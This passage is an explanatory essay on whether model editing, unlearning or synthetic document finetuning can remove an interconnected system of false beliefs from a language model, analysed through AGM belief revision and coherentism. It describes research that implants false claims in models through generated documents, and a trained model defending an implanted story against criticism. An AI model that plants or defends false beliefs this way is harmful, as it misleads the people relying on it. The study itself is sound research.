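# Can model editing undo an entrenched, interconnected system of false beliefs?

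## What it means for a language model to hold a system of false beliefs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It can answer factual questions, but some of its answers are wrong. Model editing is a family of methods for changing individual answers in a trained model, usually through a small, direct change to the numbers inside it. These methods are appealing because retraining a large model from scratch for every mistake would cost far too much.

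Editing methods mostly treat facts as separate items, with one edit for each, but many false beliefs are connected. A person who thinks the moon landings were staged usually also has views about the photographs, the astronauts and the space agency's motives, and these views support one another. Whether editing can undo connected beliefs like these in a language model depends partly on what it means for a model to hold a belief and on what makes a group of beliefs a system.

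### How a language model comes to state facts

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model produces text. The program splits a text such as "New Orleans is in" into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a step called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the position of "in" receives information about "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs again.

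The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how these computations go. Large models have billions of them. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers feed the model the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjust the weights slightly so that this token gets a higher probability next time. The model learns facts such as "New Orleans is in Louisiana" through these adjustments, and nobody enters them as records that an engineer could later look up and delete. Finetuning is further training that starts from the pretrained weights, generally with much less text and a narrower purpose. For example, developers can turn a model that predicts web pages into a chat assistant by having people rate its answers and training it towards the highly rated ones.

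Models learn different facts at different points in pretraining. *LensLapse* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting a model throughout its training, follows a small model, Pythia-70M, on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". At step 16, the model's best guess had a probability of about 3 in 10,000. By step 512, very common words dominated its predictions whatever the prompt. "Tokyo" emerged around step 8,000 of 143,000, after the model had learned some grammar and idiom. In a similar test, "Washington" emerged only around step 32,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models correctly recall facts that are frequent in the training text more often than rare ones, and that this pattern appears early and grows stronger.

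Training has no separate step that checks whether a frequently repeated claim is true, so a falsehood that many documents repeat can enter the weights the same way a fact does. Models also produce falsehoods that no document contains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors arise in pretraining because the model cannot tell incorrect statements from correct ones, and that they persist because the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Such a guess may change the next time someone asks, so it is a poor candidate for a belief.

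### A working sense of "belief"

*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2025) defines a belief as a proposition that the model considers true, whether or not it is true, and reserves "knowledge" for what is correct. Some beliefs appear outright in the training text. Others come from combining pieces of it, so a false belief need not have appeared in any single source. In the paper's invented example, a model combines "fish have gills" and "swallows fly as if swimming", concludes that swallows are fish, and so answers that swallows have gills.

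It is harder to say what "considers true" means. *Are language models rational?* (2024) presents the argument that a model that can name the capital of France seems to know it, and therefore to believe it, because knowing something involves believing it. The paper then objects that people can learn about the world from a system that only stores information, such as an encyclopedia, which has no beliefs. Other sceptics argue that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent with other such states, uniform across subjects, and used by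 the model to produce its output. They leave open whether models have states that meet this standard.

A behavioural definition of belief is enough for studying whether false beliefs can be removed. A model believes a proposition if it treats the proposition as true across questions, tasks and reasoning. This definition doesn't assume that the model has a mind or experiences, but it requires more than reciting a claim correctly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test whether a model applies a claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim under scrutiny and challenge, and whether its internal activity on the claim resembles its activity on statements it already treats as true. They found that a model instructed to pretend a claim is true does well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, so it does not believe the claim in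 this sense.

The most direct evidence that "belief" is a useful term for language models comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and used 16 different prompts for each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good support for talking about belief in capable models, but it bears on editing only indirectly, because the cases concern uncertain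 situations described in the prompt rather than stored beliefs about subjects such as baking or geography.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that a model trained on the writings of millions of people may work more like a simulator of many agents than like a single agent, with beliefs that belong to whichever character the context calls up. It may also work like a database, whose entries need not be consistent with one another. Finetuning for truthful answers pushes models towards a single outlook, but nobody knows how far. So when a change to one answer fails to carry over to related ones, the editing method may be at fault, or the model may never have held a coherent belief on the subject.

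### From a single error to a false belief system

Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. This mistake leads to others, such as a wrong answer about where the parliament sits, but the model may hold few other beliefs that support it. Once the answer changes to Canberra, there may be nothing left that implies Sydney is the capital.

A false belief system is a set of false beliefs in which some members give reasons for others. For example, the central claim of one account that Slocum and colleagues made up for their experiments is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The account also includes an invented discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans that reveal the mechanism, and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23 per cent. If the central claim is removed, the trade analysis and the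 brain scans still support it. Slocum and colleagues nevertheless describe their work as a study of isolated factual beliefs, and list larger interconnected systems among the things it does not cover.

Their most familiar false claim, that cakes bake at 450°F, can serve as the core of a much smaller system. The reasons attached to it here are for illustration:

- *p*, the target belief: cakes should be baked at 450°F.
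- *a*, a support for *p*: professional bakeries bake at 450°F.
- *b*, another support: the familiar 350°F figure is an old misprint.
- *q*, the true rival of *p*: cakes should be baked at 350°F.

The target belief is the one that an intervention is meant to remove or replace. A support is a belief, or a set of beliefs, from which the target can be inferred. In this example, the support *a* is a reason to believe *p*, if we reasonably assume that professionals know their trade. The other support, the misprint story in *b*, explains away evidence against *p*. A model that holds *b* can treat every recipe that calls for 350°F as another copy of the mistake, so it takes evidence that should support *q* only as a sign of how far the misprint spread.

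Now let someone correct *p* and nothing else. Asked for the right temperature for a cake, the model answers 350°F. Asked what professional bakeries do, it still answers 450°F, and asked why cookbooks disagree with the bakeries, it brings up the misprint. If a user then wants it to work out from all this which temperature is best, the route back to *p* is short. The bakers' practice speaks for 450°F, and the one figure that speaks against it is supposedly an error. The correction has put *q* into a model that still holds the grounds for rejecting *q*. (The logic of belief revision states exactly which supports would have to go.)

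A real model may not take that route, since models do not draw every conclusion that their beliefs allow. But they do sometimes use supporting details in this way. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account in which Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. When a second model argued that the story was incoherent, the trained model answered with other parts of the account, such as unexpectedly high turnout in rural counties, and kept its conclusion. This example shows a model using supporting details to defend one implanted story against criticism, but it does not show what happens when someone removes the conclusion and leaves those details in place.

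### Three kinds of intervention

Model editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. In the usual set-up, as Hase and colleagues describe it, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*. The editor picks a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and alters the weights until the model gives the new object instead of the old one. Ideally, answers that depend on the fact also change and unrelated answers stay the same. For the baking system, an edit would change the temperature for baking cakes from 450°F to 350°F. Almost all tests of editing instead turn true answers false. Success on these tests may not carry over to correcting false beliefs, because Hase and colleagues also cite earlier work in which inserting falsehoods proved easier than correcting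 a model's mistakes.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge without putting a new answer in its place. Developers want it mainly for private or dangerous information. A common technique is gradient ascent, which shifts the weights in the opposite direction from ordinary training, so that the model becomes less likely to produce a given text. Niwa and colleagues applied gradient ascent to false beliefs. They had the model state the belief behind a wrong answer, then made that belief less probable while strengthening the belief behind the right answer, so their method is part unlearning and part replacement. Pure unlearning of *p* would aim to remove the model's belief that cakes need 450°F, and would leave *a* and *b* unchanged unless someone included them.

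The third approach is to train on many documents. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers use one language model to write a large collection of news articles, textbooks, academic papers or similar texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. They then finetune another model on the collection, much as they would on ordinary pretraining text. Slocum and colleagues implanted the 450°F claim this way, typically using 40,000 documents per claim mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Unlike a one-line edit, documents can include reasons and background for a claim. A corpus written to repair the baking system could describe bakeries that run their ovens at 350°F and trace that temperature through a century of cookbooks that contain no misprint.

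### What a successful removal needs

Whichever method someone uses, the model must stop treating *p* as true in any wording and any kind of task, not only in answer to the question the editor used. Whether it must also adopt another belief in place of *p* is a separate choice, and often a difficult one. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, but not where the prime minister lives instead. The choice is easy in the baking example because *q* can replace *p*, but many false beliefs have no obvious replacement.

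An edit must also change the consequences of the target. Slocum and colleagues looked for effects of the 450°F claim in tasks that didn't mention it: code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimates of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment that runs so hot. A model that has lost *p* should write a different temperature into the oven's code and stop budgeting for the extra wear. If it recites 350°F but still plans kitchens for 450°F, the edit has left most of the belief in place.

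The removal also has to last. The belief might return under an unusual prompt, after further training on another subject, or because the model infers it again from *a* and *b*. Testing the model right after the edit, with the question the edit targeted, cannot detect any of this. The third possibility is specific to belief systems, and it is why removing the target belief alone may not be enough.

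Finally, the model has to keep its other knowledge. Some beliefs closest to the false system are true and useful: pizza bakes well at 450°F, old cookbooks do contain misprints, and professional bakers are generally a good source on baking. Training the model to distrust professional bakers altogether could stop *a* from supporting *p*, but the model would lose much of its accurate knowledge about bread and pastry. To make the removal of *p* last, one has reason to remove more of the beliefs around it, but each additional removal puts more true beliefs at risk.

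## What the logic of belief revision requires of a removal

In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied how to remove a proposition from a theory, or add a new one, when other propositions depend on it. Their account, called AGM theory after their initials, is still the dominant logic of belief change. It grew partly out of earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on legal codes, where repealing a rule changes little if the remaining rules still imply it. The correction in the baking example had the same weakness, because the model kept supports that still led to 450°F.

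AGM theory specifies what would have to change for the target belief to be gone. It describes ideal reasoners, so it cannot predict what a language model will do after an edit.

### Belief sets and three kinds of change

Here, ¬p means that p is false, p∧a means that both p and a hold, p∨a means that at least one of them holds, and p→a means that if p holds then a does. Greek letters such as φ and ψ stand for any belief, and φ ⊢ ψ means that ψ follows logically from φ. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from the beliefs in A.

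AGM theory represents a reasoner's beliefs as a belief set K, which is closed under logical consequence (K = Cn(K)). If a and a→p are in K, then so is p. Nobody has worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what a reasoner is committed to believing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). On this reading, a model that treats a and a→p as true is committed to p even if it never infers p.

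A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, K+q, adds q and everything that now follows, and removes nothing: K+q = Cn(K ∪ {q}).
- Contraction, K÷p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K\*q, adds q and removes whatever contradicts it.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K\*q = (K÷¬q) + q

To adopt q, the reasoner first gives up ¬q, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply ¬q, and only then adds q. An edit that only writes in q skips the first step. If the belief set K still contains ¬q, K+q would contain every sentence in the language, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. Language models can hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, which is one reason to prefer the finite lists of beliefs described below.

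Many edits do slightly more than an expansion because they overwrite the old answer. Logicians call this operation replacement and write K[p/q] for the result of replacing p with q. According to the encyclopedia, the result must contain q and must not imply p. Overwriting the stated answer meets the first condition, but p may still follow from the beliefs that support it.

### The postulates

Six basic postulates govern contraction. In the table, r stands for any sentence logically equivalent to p.

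| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K÷p | The reasoner no longer believes p. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | Contraction adds no beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K | If the reasoner never believed p, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p and r are equivalent, K÷p = K÷r | The wording of p makes no difference. |
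| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Putting p back restores every belief lost with it. |

Some of these postulates match familiar requirements on an edit. For example, an edit that changes the answer to one phrasing of a question but not to another violates extensionality. Closure and success together require that p not follow from the remaining beliefs.

Two supplementary postulates cover the removal of a conjunction. Any belief that survives both the removal of φ and the removal of ψ must survive the removal of φ∧ψ: (K÷φ) ∩ (K÷ψ) ⊆ K÷(φ∧ψ). If removing φ∧ψ also removes φ, then it must remove every belief that removing φ alone would remove: if φ ∉ K÷(φ∧ψ), then K÷(φ∧ψ) ⊆ K÷φ.

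Revision has its own closure and extensionality postulates, and four others:

- Success: q ∈ K\*q. The reasoner accepts the new belief.
- Inclusion: K\*q ⊆ K+q. Revision adds nothing beyond q and what follows from q together with the old beliefs.
- Vacuity: if ¬q ∉ K, then K\*q = K+q. If q is compatible with the old beliefs, none of them go.
- Consistency: K\*q is consistent if q is.

In *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) rank the aims behind these rules. Accepting the new information comes first, avoiding contradictions second, and preserving old beliefs third.

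Many different contractions satisfy the basic postulates. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that a procedure they called partial meet contraction produces all of these contractions and no others. It finds the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. Logic alone does not determine which subsets are best.

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes a drastic form of revision that satisfies all the AGM postulates. Whenever the new belief conflicts with any old one, this revision discards every old belief and keeps only the new one and its logical consequences (K\*q = Cn(q)). The logician Hans Rott calls it "amnesic". In the baking example, the model would believe that cakes bake at 350°F but would have no other beliefs about bread, geography or anything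 else. Satisfying the AGM postulates therefore does not protect a model from losing unrelated beliefs. Logicians have proposed further postulates that do protect them, and have shown that these are compatible with AGM theory.

### Belief bases and the cheapest cut

A belief set gives every trivial consequence the same standing as the belief that produced it. In this sense, someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. *In defense of base contraction* (Hansson, 1992) argues for an alternative called the belief base, which lists only explicitly held beliefs and leaves out what merely follows from them. When the base no longer supports a derived belief, that belief disappears without any further step.

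Two reasoners can share all their beliefs and still respond differently to the same correction. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Likewise, two language models that give the same answers before an edit may need different beliefs removed, and it may not be possible to tell which from their answers alone.

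We can now write the baking example as a base of six beliefs. Each belief has a number for its entrenchment, chosen for illustration, and the reasoner is more reluctant to give up beliefs with higher numbers.

| Belief | Meaning | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| p | Cakes should be baked at 450°F. | 0.6 |
| a | Professional bakeries bake at 450°F. | 0.5 |
| a→p | If professional bakeries bake at 450°F, cakes should be baked at 450°F. | 0.7 |
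| b | The familiar 350°F figure is an old misprint. | 0.4 |
| b→p | If the 350°F figure is a misprint, cakes should be baked at 450°F. | 0.8 |
| p→b | If cakes should be baked at 450°F, the 350°F figure is a misprint. | 0.4 |

The links in the table are stricter than ordinary reasons. A misprint in cookbooks would not by itself prove that 450°F is right, but the example treats b as if it did, because classical logic has no connection weaker than implication.

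Hansson's *Kernel contraction* develops a general method for removing a belief from such a list. A kernel of p is a subset of the base that implies p but would no longer do so if any member were removed. Here the kernels are {p}, {a, a→p} and {b, b→p}. To stop p from following, the reasoner must remove at least one member of every kernel. The method keeps every belief outside the kernels, including true beliefs that play no part in deriving p, such as that bread needs yeast.

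Since p is the only member of its own kernel, it has to go. For each of the other two kernels, the reasoner can give up either the support or the link from it to p, which makes four possible cuts. Adding up the entrenchment of the removed beliefs gives each cut a cost:

- Removing p, a and b costs 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5.
- Removing p, a→p and b costs 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.7.
- Removing p, a and b→p costs 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.9.
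- Removing p, a→p and b→p costs 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1.

The cheapest cut removes p, a and b and leaves {a→p, b→p, p→b}. Adding the numbers is a convenience, because entrenchment in AGM theory is only an order, but removing the least entrenched member of each kernel gives the same result. (One method of unlearning for language models also looks for a minimum cut.)

This cut removes a false claim about what professional bakers do and keeps the disposition to follow their practice. A different order could reverse that. If a had been at 0.7 and a→p at 0.6, the cut that gives up the least would have removed a→p. The model would still believe that bakeries use 450°F, but it would no longer treat their practice as a guide to baking cakes.

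Replacing p with its true rival q, that cakes should be baked at 350°F, requires adding q after removing p. Assume that a cake has only one right temperature, so that p and q cannot both be true. The beliefs that imply p then also imply ¬q, and the same removal that gives up p allows q to be added without contradiction. Once q is in the list, ¬p follows. Together with a→p, ¬p implies that professional bakeries do not bake at 450°F, and together with b→p, it implies that the 350°F figure is not a misprint. A full revision therefore changes the model's answers about bakeries and cookbooks as well as its answer about cakes. These further changes are ripple effects in the strict sense, because they follow logically from the new belief.

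An edit that only replaces p with q leaves the list {q, a, a→p, b, b→p, p→b}, which implies p through a and again through b, and ¬p through q. The reasoner can still repair this list because a base, unlike a belief set, can be inconsistent without containing every sentence. The encyclopedia describes external revision, which adds q first and then removes the grounds for ¬q. An editor may therefore write in the new answer first, as long as the contraction follows.

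### The entrenchment rule

For closed belief sets, Gärdenfors proposed letting entrenchment decide what goes, an approach that Gärdenfors and Makinson (1988), in *Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment*, developed. The idea is to give up first the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so a reasoner would normally sacrifice a single observation before a law of nature. Writing φ ≤ ψ for "φ is at most as entrenched as ψ", the order must satisfy five postulates:

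- Transitivity: if φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ.
- Dominance: if φ ⊢ ψ, then φ ≤ ψ. Whoever gives up ψ must also give up anything that implies it.
- Conjunctiveness: φ ≤ φ∧ψ or ψ ≤ φ∧ψ. With dominance, this makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker half.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the order.
- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

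The order then determines the contraction. If p is not a logical truth, a belief ψ survives the removal of p exactly when ψ is in K and p < p∨ψ. This condition checks whether ψ is supported independently of p. If the reasoner holds "p or ψ" more firmly than p, they can give up p and still believe "p or ψ", because ψ makes it true.

In the baking example, p, p∨a and p∨b all have an entrenchment of 0.6. Since neither disjunction is more entrenched than p, the rule removes both a and b. The belief p is logically equivalent to (p∨a)∧(a→p), so by conjunctiveness its entrenchment must equal the lower of the two parts' entrenchments. Since a→p has an entrenchment of 0.7, that of p∨a must be 0.6. The same reasoning fixes the value for p∨b. It also means the rule can never keep both a and a→p, because at least one of p∨a and a→p always has the same entrenchment as p.

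The link a→p survives because p implies it, which makes p∨(a→p) equivalent to a→p, and the entrenchment of a→p, 0.7, is higher than that of p. The link b→p survives for the same reason, with an entrenchment of 0.8. The link p→b has an entrenchment of only 0.4, but it survives because p∨(p→b) is a logical truth (if p is false, "if p then b" holds trivially), and logical truths have the highest entrenchment. The rule therefore removes p, a and b from the original list and keeps the three links, as did the cut with the smallest loss.

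### What returns when one belief returns

Suppose that after the removal the model accepts one of the lost beliefs again, perhaps because a user insists on it or it appears in a new document. The base still contains a→p, b→p and p→b. If a returns, it brings back p, and p brings back b, so the whole system is restored. If either b or p returns, it brings back the other but not a.

The result is worse for a closed belief set. The original K also contained p→a, because any closed set that contains a contains "if p then a". The base never listed this link, so it was lost along with a. Contracting the closed set keeps the link, because p∨(p→a) is a logical truth. Adding p back therefore restores a as well as b.

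This follows from the recovery postulate, which requires that re-adding p restore everything the contraction removed. The postulate is meant to keep the contraction small. Sometimes it seems right, as when a person stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket, then finds it and returns to her earlier beliefs. But the encyclopedia also describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When a friend reveals that the book is a novel, the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child at all. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should accept this without again believing that she had a son and a daughter, but recovery restores both beliefs.

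The Cleopatra case is close to that of a model trained on unreliable documents. Recovery preserves removed beliefs in the form "if p, then a", on the assumption that they were worth having. Here they are false, so a model that later accepts p also regains the other false beliefs that were removed with it. For example, accepting one claim about oven temperature would restore the model's false belief about professional bakeries, without any new evidence about bakeries.

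Logicians have found it hard to drop recovery from closed belief sets without losing something else. One seemingly milder rule, core-retainment, lets a contraction remove only beliefs that help to imply p, but on closed sets it entails recovery. Severe withdrawal, a more radical option studied by Rott and Maurice Pagnucco, keeps ψ only if ψ is more entrenched than p. In the example, a→p and b→p survive, while p→b at 0.4 and p→a at 0.5 are lost. The table shows which of the three false beliefs the model holds after one of them returns.

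| Belief re-added | Belief base, cheapest cut | Closed set, entrenchment rule | Closed set, severe withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p, a, b | p, a, b | p, a |
| b | p, b | p, a, b | p, b |
| p | p, b | p, a, b | p |

Severe withdrawal limits relapse best here, but it removes every belief whose entrenchment is 0.6 or lower, whatever its subject. It would also remove the true belief that pizza bakes well at 450°F if the model held that belief with an entrenchment of 0.5. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a scholar who believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She ought to be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows at most one of these two changes. The encyclopedia still lists finding a plausible contraction for closed sets that does not satisfy recovery as an open problem.

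### Where the theory stops

A closed belief set contains everything its members imply. Language models do not draw every conclusion open to them, so a lasting correction may not require removing every kernel in practice. The standard is also hard to apply. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no efficient general method for it is known. A language model also has no written list of beliefs that an editor could search for kernels.

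In AGM theory, belief is also all or nothing. Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that capable models hold beliefs to different degrees, and most real support comes in degrees too. Ten anecdotes about hot ovens might together make 450°F seem very likely without implying it. They would form no kernel, so a contraction could leave all ten in place.

Almeida and Casals observe that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain an entrenchment order from data, users or experts, so researchers have to measure a language model's resistance to change by experiment. Protecting beliefs with high explanatory power is also a problem when the belief system is false, because the central claim of a conspiracy theory may explain more of the surrounding beliefs than any other claim in it, which would count in favour of keeping it. AGM theory aims at consistency, and a thoroughly false set of beliefs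 can be consistent.

The last difficulty is repeated revision, which matters because developers may train or edit a model many times. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, point out that a belief set does not determine how its owner will revise it. The revision depends on a ranking of possibilities by plausibility, and AGM theory does not state how that ranking changes after each revision. They repeat an example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl in which someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, notices that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it is a mammal. One revision method that satisfies the AGM postulates makes this person forget that the animal is red.

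Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, therefore added four postulates for learning ψ and then φ:

- If φ implies ψ, the result is the same as learning φ alone.
- If φ contradicts ψ, the result is again the same as learning φ alone.
- If learning φ alone would lead to believing ψ, then so does learning ψ and then φ.
- If learning φ alone would not lead to rejecting ψ, then neither does learning ψ and then φ.

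Aravanis has described the training of small neural networks as a series of belief changes, using operations that obey these postulates. Those networks have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, so their beliefs can be written out in full, unlike those of a large language model.

Under the postulate about contradictory information, accepting the old temperature again would completely undo the correction in the baking example. Let K be the original false system, and suppose that a perfect revision replaces p with q. If the model later accepts p again, the resulting beliefs must be the same as if the revision by q had never happened, because p contradicts q: (K\*q)\*p = K\*p. Since p was already in K, K\*p is K, and the claims about bakeries and misprints return along with the temperature. Almeida and Casals describe radical revision, which makes each new belief permanent by ruling out every possibility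 in which it is false. This would prevent the relapse, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting q if q turned out to be wrong.

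## How a set of false beliefs can hold itself together: the coherentist account

Under AGM theory, a set of beliefs can be consistent and still thoroughly false. Coherentism helps explain why such a set may be hard to give up. It is a family of theories holding that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the believer's other beliefs. Critics have long objected that false beliefs can fit together as well as true ones, which is also a problem for anyone trying to correct a false belief system.

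### The web of belief

In *The Web of Belief*, Quine and Ullian (1978) treat believing as a disposition. Someone who believes that frozen food thaws on the table will, among other things, leave it there only when they want it thawed. The behavioural definition of a model's belief uses the same idea.

Their main example is a murder with three suspects. A respectable hotel's register places Abbott in Albany. Babbitt's brother-in-law says that Babbitt was visiting him in Brooklyn. Cabot claims to have been at a ski meet, but nobody can confirm it. The investigators believe that Abbott and Babbitt are innocent and that one of the three did it. Then television footage shows Cabot at the ski meet, and the beliefs contradict one another. The weak points are Babbitt's innocence and the claim that the killer is among the three. If the investigators reject Babbitt's innocence, they must also reject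 the belief that his brother-in-law told the truth. If they instead reject the claim that one of the three did it, they must drop the assumption that nobody else stood to gain. Either way, the revision spreads down from the rejected belief to whatever supported it.

Logic does not determine which belief to give up. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that we test statements about the world against experience as a group, so a believer can keep any one of them by making large enough changes to the others. A believer can even reject a plain report of what someone saw by calling it a hallucination. In the baking example, the misprint story *b* lets the model give up its trust in a recipe instead of its belief about the temperature.

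Quine and Ullian do find a limit in observation. Anyone present can check whether the cat is on the mat. Another person's report is less final, because the listener directly observes only the report and must make a further inference to trust it. A language model trained only on text has nothing but reports, including reports of cakes baked at both temperatures, so the misprint story only has to discredit other texts.

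### Justification from the whole system

If the reason for a belief is another belief, which needs a reason too, the chain of reasons must go on for ever, run in a circle, or stop at beliefs that need no further reason. Foundationalists think it stops. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour questioned whether justification runs along a chain at all. Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that BonJour held that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by being part of a sufficiently coherent one.

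BonJour gave five criteria for the coherence of a system of beliefs. The system must be logically consistent. Its coherence increases with the number and strength of the inferences that connect its beliefs, and decreases with the number of beliefs that its other beliefs make improbable. It is also less coherent if it splits into unconnected groups of beliefs or contains anomalies that it cannot explain.

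The false baking system does well by BonJour's criteria. Its beliefs are consistent, the bakers' practice and the supposed misprint both support 450°F, and the misprint explains the one awkward fact, that cookbooks print a different number. Correcting only the temperature makes the system less coherent, because the model must then treat 350°F as both a misprint and the correct temperature.

Critics of coherentism raise two related objections. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only relations among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should indicate anything about the world. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system could have equally coherent rivals that contradict it. A careful novelist could write such a rival, and the fictional Fibonacci account by Slocum and colleagues is a small example.

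BonJour replied by giving observation a place inside the system. Some beliefs are "cognitively spontaneous", meaning they come to a person involuntarily and without inference. For example, someone looks up and believes there is a red book on the desk. A system that describes the world must treat many such beliefs as reliable, which exposes it to input it does not control. A fiction might be coherent briefly, but new observations would keep disturbing it. BonJour argued that if a system stays coherent for a long time despite this input, the best explanation is that it is roughly true. He also required more than coherence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* describes a separate condition concerning the believer's own perspective, and Golovko, reviewing the relevant chapters, lists the ability to grasp by reflection roughly what one believes among the requirements.

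Many philosophers regard a special role for observation as a weak form of foundationalism, and BonJour later moved away from coherentism. Even if the reply works for people, it gives little protection to a language model whose training has ended. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. A user may give it strong evidence against 450°F, and its answer may even change, but the next user will encounter the same system of false beliefs unless developers have added a memory or trained the model further.

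### What agreement can prove

People rely on agreement as evidence, and often rightly. The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence alone, but the witnesses' agreement can make the story very probable. Lewis thought this works only if each witness is at least slightly credible on their own. BonJour thought independent agreement was enough even without this individual credibility.

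Olsson proved that Lewis was right if the witnesses are independent in the standard sense, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. Suppose a claim starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each witness is three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. Because the witnesses are independent, each report triples the odds. Two reports bring them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent, and a third brings them to 27 to 9, or 75 per cent. But if each witness is equally likely to assert the claim whether or not it is true, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many of them do.

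The documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant a claim are witnesses of the second sort. One language model wrote them all from the same invented account, and it would have written the same thing whatever the truth about ovens. Their agreement is therefore not evidence for the claim, but training a model on them can still make it believe the claim. Quine and Ullian point out that people, too, can get a belief from something that isn't evidence for it, such as a careless remark or an advertising jingle.

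Even with independent and partly reliable witnesses, greater coherence does not guarantee a greater chance of truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, and Olsson proved a related result in 2005. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims. The first set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are less reliable, and the second when they are more reliable. A measure of coherence depends only on the content of the claims and their prior probabilities, so it must rank the two sets the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one. Olsson considered two witnesses who report the same claim. He varied the claim's initial probability and then chose a probability of reliability that reverses the ranking. Both results hold for any measure of coherence, except trivial ones in Olsson's case.

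Coherentists have answered in several ways. Michael Huemer disputes the standard definition of independence. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in which, on almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of beliefs was usually also the more probable one. Coherence may therefore still be a useful rule of thumb. But the proofs already assume conditions that favour coherence, which beliefs learned from a single fiction do not meet.

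### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

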